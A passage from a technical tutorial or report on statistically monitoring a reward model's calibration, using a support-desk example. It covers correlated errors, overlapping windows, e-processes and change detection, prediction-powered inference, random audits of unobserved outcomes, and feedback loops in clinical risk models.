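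These effects come from correlations that look negligible. An asset correlation of 5% makes the correlation between two borrowers' defaults only 0.4%, and typical default correlations are between 0.5% and 3%. Such small correlations matter because all borrowers in a year form one cluster, so m in the design effect is 1,000 or 10,000. If the default correlation is 1%, a year of data is equivalent to at most 100 independent borrowers. For the support desk, a τ of 0.05 and a σ of 0.42 imply a correlation of 1.4% between any two errors in a quarter. For estimating the long-run gap, one quarter is therefore equivalent to at most about 72 independent tickets.

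Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, proposed a warning system that allows for correlation between defaults. The light starts green, turns yellow at the number of defaults that would be reached 5% of the time if the forecast were correct, and turns red at the number that would be reached 0.1% of the time. Suppose a bank forecasts 10 defaults among 1,000 loans and has 30. If defaults were independent, the light would turn red at 21, so the forecast would look plainly wrong. With an asset correlation of 5%, yellow starts at 24 or 25 defaults and red at 47 to 50, depending on the approximation, so the light is yellow. With a correlation of 20%, yellow starts at 39 or higher, so the light is green.

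The same data can therefore produce any of the three colours, and one year of defaults isn't enough to determine which correlation is right. Tasche suggested leaving the choice to national supervisors, and thought 5% appropriate for Germany. There is no established correlation for reward models, so a company that uses this method should publish its assumed correlation along with the result.

The Basel Committee also describes a test that needs no assumed correlation, because it estimates the variation from the differences between years:

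z = sum of the yearly forecast errors / (√T × standard deviation of the yearly errors)

The test counts each year as one observation, so defaults within a year may depend on each other in any way. This also means the test has only moderate power with five years of data, the minimum that bank regulators required.

The Committee's researchers concluded that no really powerful test of calibration existed and that correlation might make one impossible. Tests that assume independence often reject good models, and tests that allow for correlation detect only the most obvious failures. They suggested using the binomial test as an early warning that prompts closer inspection but has no immediate consequences for the model. The support desk could treat its z of 3.8 the same way and look for an outage, a new ticket type or a change in how it records outcomes.

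### Overlapping windows

If a company measures more often to get more periods, its measurements may share data. European banking rules, for example, allow banks to calculate one-year default rates every quarter. Kurth, Nendel and Streicher (2023) explain in *A hypothesis test for the long-term calibration in rating systems* that most banks with few defaults prefer quarterly calculation because it captures short loans that an annual count would miss and depends less on the choice of starting date.

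Successive windows share nine months, so a single default can appear in four of them. If defaults occur evenly through time, rates that start one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Over a long series, the variance of the average is

1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4

times what it would be if the rates were independent. Twenty quarterly rates therefore carry about as much information as five separate years. The same applies to a dashboard that recalculates the calibration gap every week from the last 30 days of tickets. Neighbouring values share 23 of their 30 days, and a year of weekly values contains only about 12 separate months.

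Kurth and colleagues show that the average of the overlapping rates is still approximately normal, so a bank can test the average once it has the right variance. They warn that a large total number of customers doesn't guarantee approximate normality. With a million customers on the first date and one on the second, half of the average depends on whether that one customer defaults.

### Dependence from week to week

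Periods without shared items can still be dependent, because the effects of a product fault or a busy season often last for weeks. Suppose the correlation between the calibration gaps of two neighbouring weeks is φ, and it shrinks to φ² for weeks two apart, φ³ for weeks three apart, and so on. In a long series, the variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

than with independent weeks. With φ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so a year of weekly values is worth about six independent weeks.

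The forecast breakdown test allows for correlation between weeks by using a long-run variance estimate, which econometricians call autocorrelation-robust. The estimate gives less weight to covariances between weeks that are further apart, because covariance estimates for distant weeks rest on few pairs and are mostly noise.

The block bootstrap reaches a similar result by resampling. For a year of data, the steps are:

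1. List every run of four consecutive weeks.
2. Draw 13 of these blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial year.
3. Compute the average gap, or any other statistic.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results.

Within each block, the weeks keep their original order and dependence. To compare two periods, the analyst resamples each one separately, because mixing them would count the change between them as noise.

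Both methods fail when the dependence lasts longer than the analyst allows for. With φ = 0.8, using four-week blocks increases the estimated variance by a factor of only about 3.1 instead of 9, so the standard error is about 40% too small. Longer blocks capture more of the dependence, but a year contains only four separate 13-week blocks, too few to estimate a variance well.

### Slow drift or strong dependence

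Slow drift and strong dependence can look the same in one short series. Suppose the weekly calibration gap rises steadily from 0 to 0.12 over a year, with independent weekly noise of 0.02. The gaps in neighbouring weeks then have a correlation of about 0.7. An analyst who treats this correlation as dependence will widen the standard error and may dismiss the drift, as with the long bad spell in the breakdown test. An analyst who fits a straight line instead will find a slope with a t-statistic of nearly 13.

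The second analyst is right in this case, but the same method can produce a false trend. Suppose the gap has no trend and varies around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, and φ is 0.95. The first and last weeks of a year will differ by 0.12 or more about 8% of the time. A straight line fitted to such a year fits much of the slow movement, so the remaining deviations look more independent than they are, which overstates the slope's significance.

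A longer series helps distinguish steady drift from variation around a fixed mean, because a gap that only varies eventually returns to the mean, while drift continues. Measuring more often over the same period doesn't help, because daily values would show the same single rise in more detail.

The company can get an answer sooner with a comparison group exposed to the same shocks. If it suspects that its newly trained assistant has made the reward model less accurate, it could keep a random tenth of its customers on the old assistant and collect 1,000 labels from each group in the same quarter, ten per customer as before. If the gap is 0.12 for the new assistant and 0.02 for the old one, the standard error of the difference is 0.031 and z is 3.2. An outage that affects both groups equally cancels out, so the company doesn't need to estimate τ. However, the company also can't use this comparison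 to detect a real decline that affects both groups equally, such as one caused by a product update that makes a standard fix stop working.

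## Continuous monitoring and false alarms

The error rates in the last two sections apply to a single look at the data, on a date chosen in advance. A company with a dashboard looks every week. If it runs an independent test at the 5% level each week and the reward model never changes, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year, and should expect two or three.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them. Successive tests share most of their tickets, yet 52 evenly spaced looks still produce a false alarm about 32% of the time. That figure rises towards 100% as the company keeps looking. Dividing the 5% equally among the looks restores the guarantee, but the company must decide the number of looks beforehand.

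### A bet against the reward model

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone inspects it. The easiest way to build one is to imagine a gambler who bets that the reward model's scores are too high. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each labelled ticket, let g = score − outcome, which is positive if the ticket stayed unsolved and negative or zero if it was solved. After each ticket,

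new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λg)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.3 and a score of 0.8, an unsolved ticket multiplies the wealth by 1.24 and a solved one by 0.94. If such tickets really have an 80% chance of success, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.24 + 0.8 × 0.94 = 1, so the bet is fair. The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

The null hypothesis is that the expected value of g, given everything that happened before the ticket, is never above zero. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts:

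1. Given the past, the expected factor 1 + λg is at most 1, so expected wealth never rises.
2. Let the gambler stop on reaching 20, or after T tickets if that comes first. Expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1.
3. Wealth is never negative, so its expected value is at least 20 times the probability of having reached 20.
4. That probability is therefore at most 1/20. This is true for every T, so it also holds without any time limit.

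This result is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. It lets the company check after every ticket and stop or continue for any reason.

To see how fast the alarm responds to a real problem, take the support desk's gap of 0.12 and standard deviation of 0.42. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth per ticket is approximately

λ × mean of g − (λ²/2) × mean of g² = 0.3 × 0.12 − 0.045 × (0.42² + 0.12²) = 0.0274

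The alarm threshold is ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so reaching it takes roughly 3.0/0.0274 ≈ 110 labelled tickets on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 50. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed sample size would need about 76 tickets for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap, so being able to check at any time requires fairly few extra tickets here.

The size of the bet matters more. With λ = 0.3, a constant gap of 0.02 makes wealth shrink in the long run, because the gambler stakes too much on a small advantage. Dividing the initial wealth among several values of λ, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and tracking the total fixes this. The total is also an e-process, and it would reach 20 after at most about 116 tickets on average if the gap were 0.12. If the gap were 0.02, the bet with λ = 0.1 would get there after about 3,900 tickets.

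Averaging also replaces the usual correction for multiple tests. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) gives the example of a team that checks ten coverage levels of a forecast at once, such as whether 90% of outcomes fall within the 90% intervals. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Averaging ten e-processes that run on the same stream keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, even when the e-processes depend on each other.

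### Right at every step or right on average

The proof requires the scores to be right, or too low, at every step given the past, which is a stronger condition than being right on average. It doesn't require independent tickets or a stable mix of customers, and the solve rate may rise and fall as long as the scores follow it.

Suppose the reward model gives every ticket a score of 0.7, and each customer sends ten tickets in a row. The assistant solves all ten for 70% of customers and none for the other 30%, because they have an unusual set-up. The scores are calibrated overall, but once a customer's first ticket fails, the next nine are certain to fail too, and the gambler wins every time. Ten failures multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.21¹⁰ = 6.7 and ten successes multiply it by 0.91¹⁰ = 0.39, so expected wealth more than doubles with each customer. If the first two customers both have failing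 tickets, which happens 9% of the time, that is enough for an alarm. After ten customers, the chance of an alarm is 28%.

The alarm correctly rejects the null hypothesis, since the scores don't account for information from the first ticket. But it would mislead a company that only wanted to know whether 70% of tickets get solved. The company could instead bet once per customer on that customer's mean gap, which makes the bets fair if customers are independent. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier and λ = 0.9, detecting a gap of 0.12 would then take about 36 customers, or 360 tickets.

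Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, distinguish a strong null hypothesis, which must hold at every step, from a weak one about the average so far. In their example, one forecaster is much worse than another on six days of the week and slightly better on Sundays. The strong null that this forecaster is never better is false, so a powerful test will reject it, even though the forecaster is worse on average. Similarly, a gambler who bet against the reward model only on Sundays could make a large profit if its scores were too high only on that day.

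Choe and Ramdas test the weak null with a different e-process. In its simplest form, adapted to the calibration gap, it is

E = exp(λ × sum of g − λ²t/8)

after t tickets. Let μ be the expected value of g for each ticket given the past. If the sum of g − μ replaced the sum of g, the expected value of this expression would never rise, because g can take only two values, one apart, once the score is known. Under the weak null, the sum of μ is never positive, so E is no larger than that expression and reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. With λ = 0.3 and a gap of 0.12, E takes about 121 tickets to reach 20, hardly more than the simple bet.

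The weak null doesn't solve the problem of the dependent customers, however, because μ is still conditional on the past. After one failing customer, the average of μ over the ten tickets is 0.63, so the company would still have to bet once per customer.

The same mathematics gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a probability of, say, 95%, all contain the true average. For the calibration gap, a simple version is about ±0.05 after 1,000 independent tickets, compared with ±0.026 for an ordinary interval, which is valid for only one look. Choe and Ramdas applied a tighter version to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They found that betting odds forecast the results better on average than the website FiveThirtyEight, but the interval took about 10,000 games to exclude a difference of zero.

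### The same as before

A third null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tests it with a procedure called PITMonitor. PIT stands for probability integral transform, the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If a forecaster gave rainfall of up to 8 mm a probability of 0.9 and 8 mm fell, the PIT is 0.9. PITMonitor works as follows:

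1. Rank each new PIT among all those so far. If their distribution has not changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. Turn the rank into a number between 0 and 1, and bet on where it will fall, based on where earlier ones fell.
3. Start a new series of bets at every observation, giving the series that starts at observation k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights add up to 1, so the total is still an e-process.
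4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 20.

PITMonitor needs no validation period and doesn't detect a constant error. If the support desk's scores had been 0.12 too high since the first day, it would raise no alarm. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, though a histogram of the PITs helps show whether calibration improved or worsened. Its guarantee assumes that PITs are independent draws from one distribution until the change, so, unlike the simple bet, it can give false alarms when conditions merely fluctuate.

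The hypothesis that a proxy's owner cares about is usually closest to the weak null. Managers who report the number of solved tickets can accept scores that are too high on Sundays if the weekly total is right. They can also accept a small error, and they care more about recent tickets than about the average since launch. Valentin suggests tolerances of 0.01 to 0.05 for coverage. Replacing g with g − 0.05 allows for the 0.05 margin from the comparison of quarters, but it raises the average delay of the weak-null test from about 120 tickets to about 310. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests a running average against a nominal level, so only harmful changes should trigger its alarm.

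### Outcomes that arrive late

All these bets require each outcome to be known before the next score is issued, but at the support desk outcomes take 30 days. Suppose an outage on day 25 reopens many tickets closed in the previous weeks. Once the outcomes for day 1 show unusually many failures, a gambler can predict the failures for day 2 as well. The scores were issued before the outage and could have been perfectly calibrated given what anyone knew then, but bets against them would still win day after day.

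*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) handles outcomes that arrive h steps late by splitting the bets into h separate series. If the company bets once a day on that day's mean gap and h = 30, the first series contains days 1, 31, 61 and so on, and the second contains days 2, 32, 62 and so on. Within a series, each outcome is known by the time of the next score, so the company can multiply the factors as before. It then averages the 30 products.

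Under the null, the probability that this average is at least 20 on any date fixed in advance is at most 5%. This bound may not hold if the analyst chooses when to stop, because the average is not an e-process. An analyst who sees outcomes as they arrive can guess how pending bets will turn out and stop just before the losing ones are counted. Arnold and colleagues show that a company can still use a fixed alarm threshold if it replaces each product with its highest value so far and multiplies the threshold by e × ln h. For h = 30 this factor is 9.2, which raises the threshold from 20 to 185.

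This protection makes detection much slower. The support company collects about 11 labels a day. If outcomes were immediate, daily bets with λ = 0.9 would detect a gap of 0.12 in about a month. With a seven-day outcome and seven series, detection would take about 11 months. With a 30-day outcome, it would take more than four years, because each series gets only one bet every 30 days. If the company instead assumed that tickets were independent, it could use the simple bet on each ticket after 30 days, and would need about ten days of tickets plus the 30-day wait. Assuming independence is more practical for most companies, as long as they understand that an alarm may mean an outage.

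In either case, the company must wait the full 30 days before counting any ticket, even one that a customer reopens early. Otherwise it would count failures before successes, and wealth could reach 20 even if the scores were calibrated.

### Detection rates and delays

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The forecasts came from a neural network that was well calibrated before the change. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN, an older method that compares recent data with earlier data in a window of varying length, did better in every scenario, raising a false alarm in 0.9% of streams and detecting the change in 99.1%.

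| Change | PITMonitor, mean delay | ADWIN, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN has no guaranteed limit on false alarms over unlimited monitoring, so its 0.9% rate may not hold for longer streams. But someone who monitors for a limited time gains little from PITMonitor's guarantee if PITMonitor takes 17 times as long to detect a local problem. With default settings, four other standard methods raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams.

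The delay of 1,919 observations is most of the 2,500 available. The three steps were evenly spaced, so a typical alarm came only after the last and largest one. Local problems are slow to detect because unaffected items dilute them. If the reward model overestimates one of ten equally common ticket types by 0.12 and is right about the rest, the overall gap is 0.012, and detection would take about 7,300 tickets even with the best choice of λ. With a separate e-process for each type, averaged as before, the e-process for the affected type would have to reach at most 200 to raise an alarm. That takes about 190 tickets of that type, or 1,900 in total.

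*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a safety monitor that runs a separate betting process for each possible decision threshold and marks a threshold as unreliable once there is enough evidence that its risk is too high.

In Valentin's experiment, a real fault often produced too little evidence to raise an alarm. A simulated robot drifted steadily, but the program that estimated its position didn't allow for drift, so its uncertainty estimates were too narrow. An e-process monitored whether the 90% intervals contained the true position 90% of the time, over 500 steps and 20 runs at each level of drift. At the normal level, 3 of the 20 runs raised an alarm, and those alarms had a median delay of about 330 steps. At twice that level, 9 of 20 did, with a median delay of 143 steps. At half the normal level, none did. Valentin regards this last result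 as consistent with the intended false alarm rate, but the program's estimates were wrong in those runs too, so the lack of alarms is better evidence of missed faults than of a low false alarm rate.

### How a good past delays an alarm

A gambler who bets against a good reward model loses money. With no gap and λ = 0.3, wealth shrinks by about 0.8% per ticket, to about 0.0004 after 1,000 tickets. If a gap of 0.12 then appears, the gambler must first win back what was lost, so the alarm takes about 400 tickets instead of 110. If the gap appears after 10,000 tickets, the alarm takes about 3,000.

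PITMonitor limits this loss by starting new series, because a series that starts just after the change has lost nothing. But its weight is tiny, so it needs much more evidence. With the simple bets, weights like PITMonitor's would cut the delay after 10,000 good tickets to at most about 780. PITMonitor's own bets also adapt slowly after a long stable period, and new observations start to look normal as they join the ranking. Farran warns that the signal may fade before an alarm, and suggests resetting the betting record periodically.

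Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, remove the shrinking weights. In the simplest version, a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins before every ticket, and the company tracks the sum R of everyone's wealth:

new R = (old R + 1) × (1 + λg)

Under the null, R rises by at most 1 per ticket on average, so it takes at least c tickets on average to reach a threshold c. With c = 10,000, the company can expect at least 10,000 tickets, or two and a half years of labels, before a false alarm. Detecting a gap of 0.12 takes at most about 340 tickets on average, however long the good period before it.

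A detector that keeps restarting gives a weaker guarantee than a single e-process, because it will eventually raise a false alarm, while a single e-process has a 95% chance of never raising one. Restarting suits a company that investigates each alarm and then carries on. The single e-process is safer for a one-off decision with serious consequences, such as whether to stop a costly training run. Neither method requires knowing the size of the gap. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that a weighted average of detectors with different bets is also a detector.

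Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used both kinds of rule on models that predict whether homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more do so, which upsets calibration even if the model still identifies the right loans. Xu removes this effect by taking the number of early repayments each month as given. If exactly one of two loans is repaid, for instance, the probability that it is the one with the higher score is

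1 / (1 + exp(−b × difference in log-odds))

where b is the calibration slope. The intercept, which carries the overall level, cancels out.

Xu tracked a model frozen in 2015 over 116 months of new loan data. An e-process with a fixed start tested whether the slope had stayed above 0.646, and it never raised an alarm. A rule that restarted every month tested whether the slope had stayed constant, and in April 2018 it signalled a fall. The two results are compatible because the slope could fall without dropping below 0.646, and its estimate over the whole period was 0.76. Nobody knows the true slope, so the data can't show whether the April alarm was correct. When Xu simulated a constant slope on the same loans, the restarting rule raised a false alarm in less than 2% of runs.

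For a second model, which Xu retrained every year, simulations with a constant slope reproduced 70% of the variance in monthly AUC (95% interval 48% to 100%). Most of the variation in monthly AUC may therefore have occurred without any change in how well the scores predicted outcomes.

### Testing for a return to baseline

After an alarm and a repair, the company wants to know when it can trust the scores again. The absence of new alarms can't prove that the scores are trustworthy, just as a non-significant difference can't prove stability.

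Regis and Serra (2026), in *Return-to-Baseline Testing via Empirically Calibrated e-processes*, developed a test for whether a medical signal, such as a baby's heart rate after its mother has received a drug, has returned to its baseline. They measure how far the signal departs from the baseline in each new period and divide by a typical departure during the baseline. They declare a return the first time this ratio falls below 20. If the signal is back to normal, the ratio averages about 1, so the chance that it is high enough in a given period for the test to miss the return is at most about 5%.

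This bound does not cover declaring a return too early. In four of five simulated settings, the test found the correct period 90% to 96% of the time. In the fifth, where it compared only eight time points per period instead of 64, it declared a return five periods too early in 96.7% of runs. Regis and Serra attribute this to time points at which the two signals hardly differ. Another reason is probably that the measure, as they define it, cannot exceed the number of time points, so with eight points it cannot reach a threshold of 20. The test also keeps the smallest value, so a single period that happens to look normal is enough to end the search.

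Trusting a reward model too early is usually the worse error. The company can control that error by reversing the bet, so that the null hypothesis is a gap of at least 0.05 and each new ticket multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(0.05 − g). The company then declares a recovery only when the wealth reaches 20. If the gap stays at 0.05 or more, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. With λ = 0.3 and a true gap of zero, reaching 20 takes about 430 tickets after the repair, nearly four times as many as it took to detect the original gap of 0.12.

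## Scarce, late and selectively observed outcomes

The support desk handles 20,000 tickets a quarter but labels only 1,000, or about 11 a day, because an employee has to check whether a customer's next message concerns the same problem. At that rate, collecting the 430 tickets for the recovery test takes about 39 days, and the last outcomes arrive 30 days later. A ticket type that makes up a tenth of the traffic gets about eight labels a week, so the margin of error on its weekly calibration gap is about ±0.29.

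Too few labels make an estimate noisy, and late labels make it out of date. If the company learns outcomes only for answers that the reward model approved, the estimate can be wrong however many labels there are.

### Combining a few labels with many scores

The company has a score for every ticket, which suggests using the scores to make up for missing labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this without assuming that the predictions are accurate. To estimate the share of solved tickets from n labelled tickets and N unlabelled ones, they add a correction to the mean score:

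estimate = mean score of the N unlabelled tickets + mean of (y − s) over the n labelled tickets

In quarter 4 this gives 0.78 − 0.12 = 0.66. If the labelled tickets are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, because the second term removes whatever error the first contains. Its variance is

Var(s)/N + Var(y − s)/n

Suppose the company has 200 labels and 10,000 unlabelled tickets. The outcome has a variance of 0.224, the scores have a variance of 0.048, and the error y − s has a variance of 0.176 (a standard deviation of 0.42). Using the labels alone gives an estimate with a variance of 0.224/200 = 0.00112. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.048/10,000 + 0.176/200 ≈ 0.00089, about a fifth lower. Adding the 10,000 scores therefore reduces the variance about as much as adding 50 labels would. A million scores would reduce it hardly any further, because nearly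 all the remaining variance comes from estimating the average error with only 200 labels.

The gain shrinks as the proxy decays. A reward model whose scores no longer have anything to do with the outcome makes the estimate worse than labels alone, because the scores then only add noise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) limits the damage by multiplying the scores in both terms by a weight λ. The best weight is

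λ = Cov(y, s) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(s)]

and it lowers the variance by a fraction r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between score and outcome. The table keeps the variances of score and outcome fixed.

| Correlation r | Change in variance, λ = 1 | Change in variance, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | −21% | −21% |
| 0.30 | −6% | −9% |
| 0.20 | +3% | −4% |
| 0.00 | +22% | 0% |

But the best weight has to be estimated, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that this uses the same scarce labels. If scores and outcomes were normally distributed and N were very large, estimating the weight would help only when r² exceeds 1/(n − 2), which requires a correlation above 0.07 with 200 labels and above 0.24 with 20.

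Yes-or-no judges have to be quite accurate to help much. A judge that correctly labels 80% of solved tickets and 80% of unsolved ones would lower the variance here by about a tenth at full weight, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), while one that correctly labels 90% of each would lower it by more than half.

The method also has two requirements that are easy to break. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data. If the company had trained its reward model on the same 200 tickets, the errors on them would be unusually small and the correction too weak. The labels must also come from the same period as the unlabelled tickets. Combining quarter 4's mean score with quarter 1's mean error of zero would give a solve rate of 78% instead of 66%.

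Unlabelled scores are no help at all in estimating the calibration gap. Subtracting the estimated solve rate from the mean score gives

mean score − [mean score + mean of (y − s)] = mean of (s − y) over the labelled tickets

The company can't use a calibrated reward model's own scores to reduce the number of labelled outcomes it needs to check that model for bias. The unlabelled scores cancel out of the bias estimate, and reweighting them doesn't help because a calibrated model's errors are uncorrelated with its scores. A different predictor could help, such as a judge that uses the customer's next message to detect the reward model's errors.

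### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the same estimator to continuous monitoring. The risk is a model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method, PPRM, works as follows:

1. Before deployment, estimate the model's normal risk and compute an upper bound for it.
2. At each step, collect a few labelled items and more unlabelled ones. A predictor, which can be a judge or the deployed model itself, supplies a synthetic label for every item.
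3. Compute the mean loss on the unlabelled items from their synthetic labels, and correct it with the labelled items as above.
4. Choose the weight on the synthetic labels from earlier steps only, so that the estimate stays unbiased.
5. Average the estimates since deployment and compute a lower bound that is valid at every step.
6. Raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus a tolerance.

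The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates, however good or bad the predictor is. In the main experiments this sum was 25%, which is much laxer than the usual 5% and shortens the delays. In a separate check on question answering, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

Each step supplied one labelled item and 15 unlabelled items. The table shows when, on average, the running risk exceeded the permitted level and when each method raised an alarm.

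| Task | Limit exceeded | Alarm, labels only | Alarm, PPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Answering questions that become harder at step 200 | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

In the second task, PPRM needed about 300 labels after the questions became harder, while the method that used labels alone needed 330. This is a modest reduction, given that PPRM also used 15 extra predictions per step. A third method, which used no labels after deployment, raised no alarm during the image experiment.

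Better predictors shortened the delay. The alarm came at about step 450 with synthetic labels from GPT-4.1 and at about step 509 with those from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Fixing the weight at 1 delayed the small model's alarm to about step 528, nearly as late as with labels alone. With an inaccurate predictor in the image task, the adaptive version did about as well as labels alone, while the fixed version could do worse. One reason is that adding and subtracting predictions at full weight widens the range of possible estimates from [0, 1] to [−1, 2]. This loosens the bound, so the predictor has to reduce the variance enough to compensate.

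GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, part of the documentation for a Python library, tested PPRM on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches. Each batch had 160 items, 40 of them labelled. The permitted false alarm rate was 20%. The actual rate stayed near zero for both PPRM and labels alone, but it exceeded 20% before the end of the stream when a fresh confidence interval was computed for every batch. PPRM detected real changes faster than labels alone did. However, the simulated proxy always moved with the true risk and kept a correlation of 0.85 with it, compared with 0.46 at the support desk, so the test did not cover a proxy that decays.

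In these experiments, an alarm means that the deployed model has become worse, and the proxy only helps detect this sooner. To monitor the reward model itself, the company would use the reward model's squared error (s − y)² as the loss and take the synthetic labels from another judge.

### Outcomes only for approved answers

So far, the labelled tickets have been a random sample. Suppose the company now sends the assistant's answer only if it scores above 0.8, and an employee answers the other tickets. Nobody learns whether the rejected answers would have solved the problem. In the table, each month has 10,000 tickets.

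| Score of the assistant's answer | Tickets | Mean score | Would solve the ticket, month 1 | Would solve the ticket, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.88 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.8 or below | 6,000 | 0.55 | 55% | 75% |

The reward model is right on average in month 1. In month 2 it scores the lower group 20 points too low, and employees rewrite 4,500 answers that would have worked. The company's data look the same in both months because the company only has outcomes from the first row. Collecting more outcomes from that row wouldn't help, and neither would reweighting them, since no weight can make up for a group with no observations.

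The remedy is a random audit. The company sends 5% of the low-scoring answers anyway, chosen at random, and divides each observed outcome by π, the probability of observing it:

estimated number solved = Σ y/π over the observed tickets

Here π is 1 above the threshold and 0.05 below it. In month 2 the audit covers 300 answers, of which about 225 solve the ticket. The estimate is 3,520 + 225/0.05 = 8,020, which matches the true number. The estimate is right on average because an item with a 1-in-20 chance of being observed counts 20 times when it is observed. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) use the same weights for hospital patients in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, and note that when the probabilities are known, removing the bias requires no further assumptions.

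The weights increase the variance. The standard error of the estimated solve rate is about 2.9 percentage points, although the company has 4,300 outcomes. It falls to about 1.5 points if the company multiplies the audited solve rate of 75% by the known number of low-scoring tickets, 6,000, instead of adding up weights. With a weight of w for each label, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

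(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is about 800 with the 5% audit. With a 1% audit, it drops to about 170 because only 60 answers represent 6,000.

The audit is also bad for customers, because about 75 of the 300 audited answers fail. The audit could focus on answers where the predictor is least certain to reduce this harm, but Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that for prediction-powered means, this is no better in large samples than a fixed labelling budget. Auditing fewer answers would also reduce the harm. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) finds that when the judge's predictions are good, the minimum probability of asking a person can be lower at the same precision. That minimum can't reach zero, because this would require a perfect judge, and no judge can reproduce noisy human preferences perfectly.

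A safety monitor is harder to audit, because nobody should release a dangerous output just to observe the outcome. Experts can instead read a random sample of blocked outputs to find unnecessary blocks, but their judgement of an output may not match what would have happened if it had been released.

### Acting on a score changes the outcome

Sometimes the company's response to a score changes the outcome it later observes. If a low score prompts an employee to step in and solve the ticket, the ticket stays closed and the low score looks like a mistake.

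Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 40% risk of readmission for 1,000 patients and a 10% risk for 4,000 others, and both figures are correct under ordinary care. Without extra treatment, 800 patients are readmitted and the model's AUC is 0.68. If the hospital instead gives extra treatment to everyone in the high-risk group and lowers their risk to 10%, only 500 patients are readmitted. Both groups then have the same readmission rate, so the AUC is 0.50, no better than chance. The AUC is lower because the hospital used the model to prevent readmissions, even though the predictions are still correct for ordinary care.

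Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, more of those patients may die, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes conditions under which deploying a model causes harm even though its discrimination remains good, and notes that worse discrimination can be a sign of benefit. A support company that gave low-scoring tickets less attention could likewise make its reward model look more predictive.

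Retraining can then undo the benefit. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns that a model fitted to the new data also learns the effect of the old model. In the example, a retrained model would give all 5,000 patients a 10% risk. If the hospital then stopped the extra treatment, the high-risk group's readmission rate would return to 40%.

Using only untreated patients, whose outcomes the intervention hasn't changed, can give the right calibration but the wrong AUC unless the patients are reweighted. Suppose the hospital leaves a random tenth of the high-risk group untreated. Their readmission rate is still 40%, so a calibration check at that score is accurate. But the AUC among all untreated patients is only 0.54, because just 100 of them are high-risk. Weighting those 100 patients by 10 brings it back to 0.68.

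Doctors rarely choose at random which patients to treat. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) prove in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that monitoring the calibration of untreated patients remains valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, treatment doesn't depend on the outcome they would have had without it. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. For example, untreated patients with a score of 0.4 might have a risk of only 30% because doctors treat the sicker ones. If that bias stays constant, a rise to 35% still reveals a change of five points.

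Neither condition guarantees fast detection. In the paper's simulations, detection took much longer when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the model failed mostly among high-risk patients. The chance of detecting the failure fell by 30% when doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model failed.

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on records of nausea after surgery, with a permitted false alarm rate of 20%. It raised an alarm in late 2020 for a model frozen before the COVID-19 pandemic, and pointed to a change that began in May. Both the hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs and the mix and health of its surgical patients had changed, so the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

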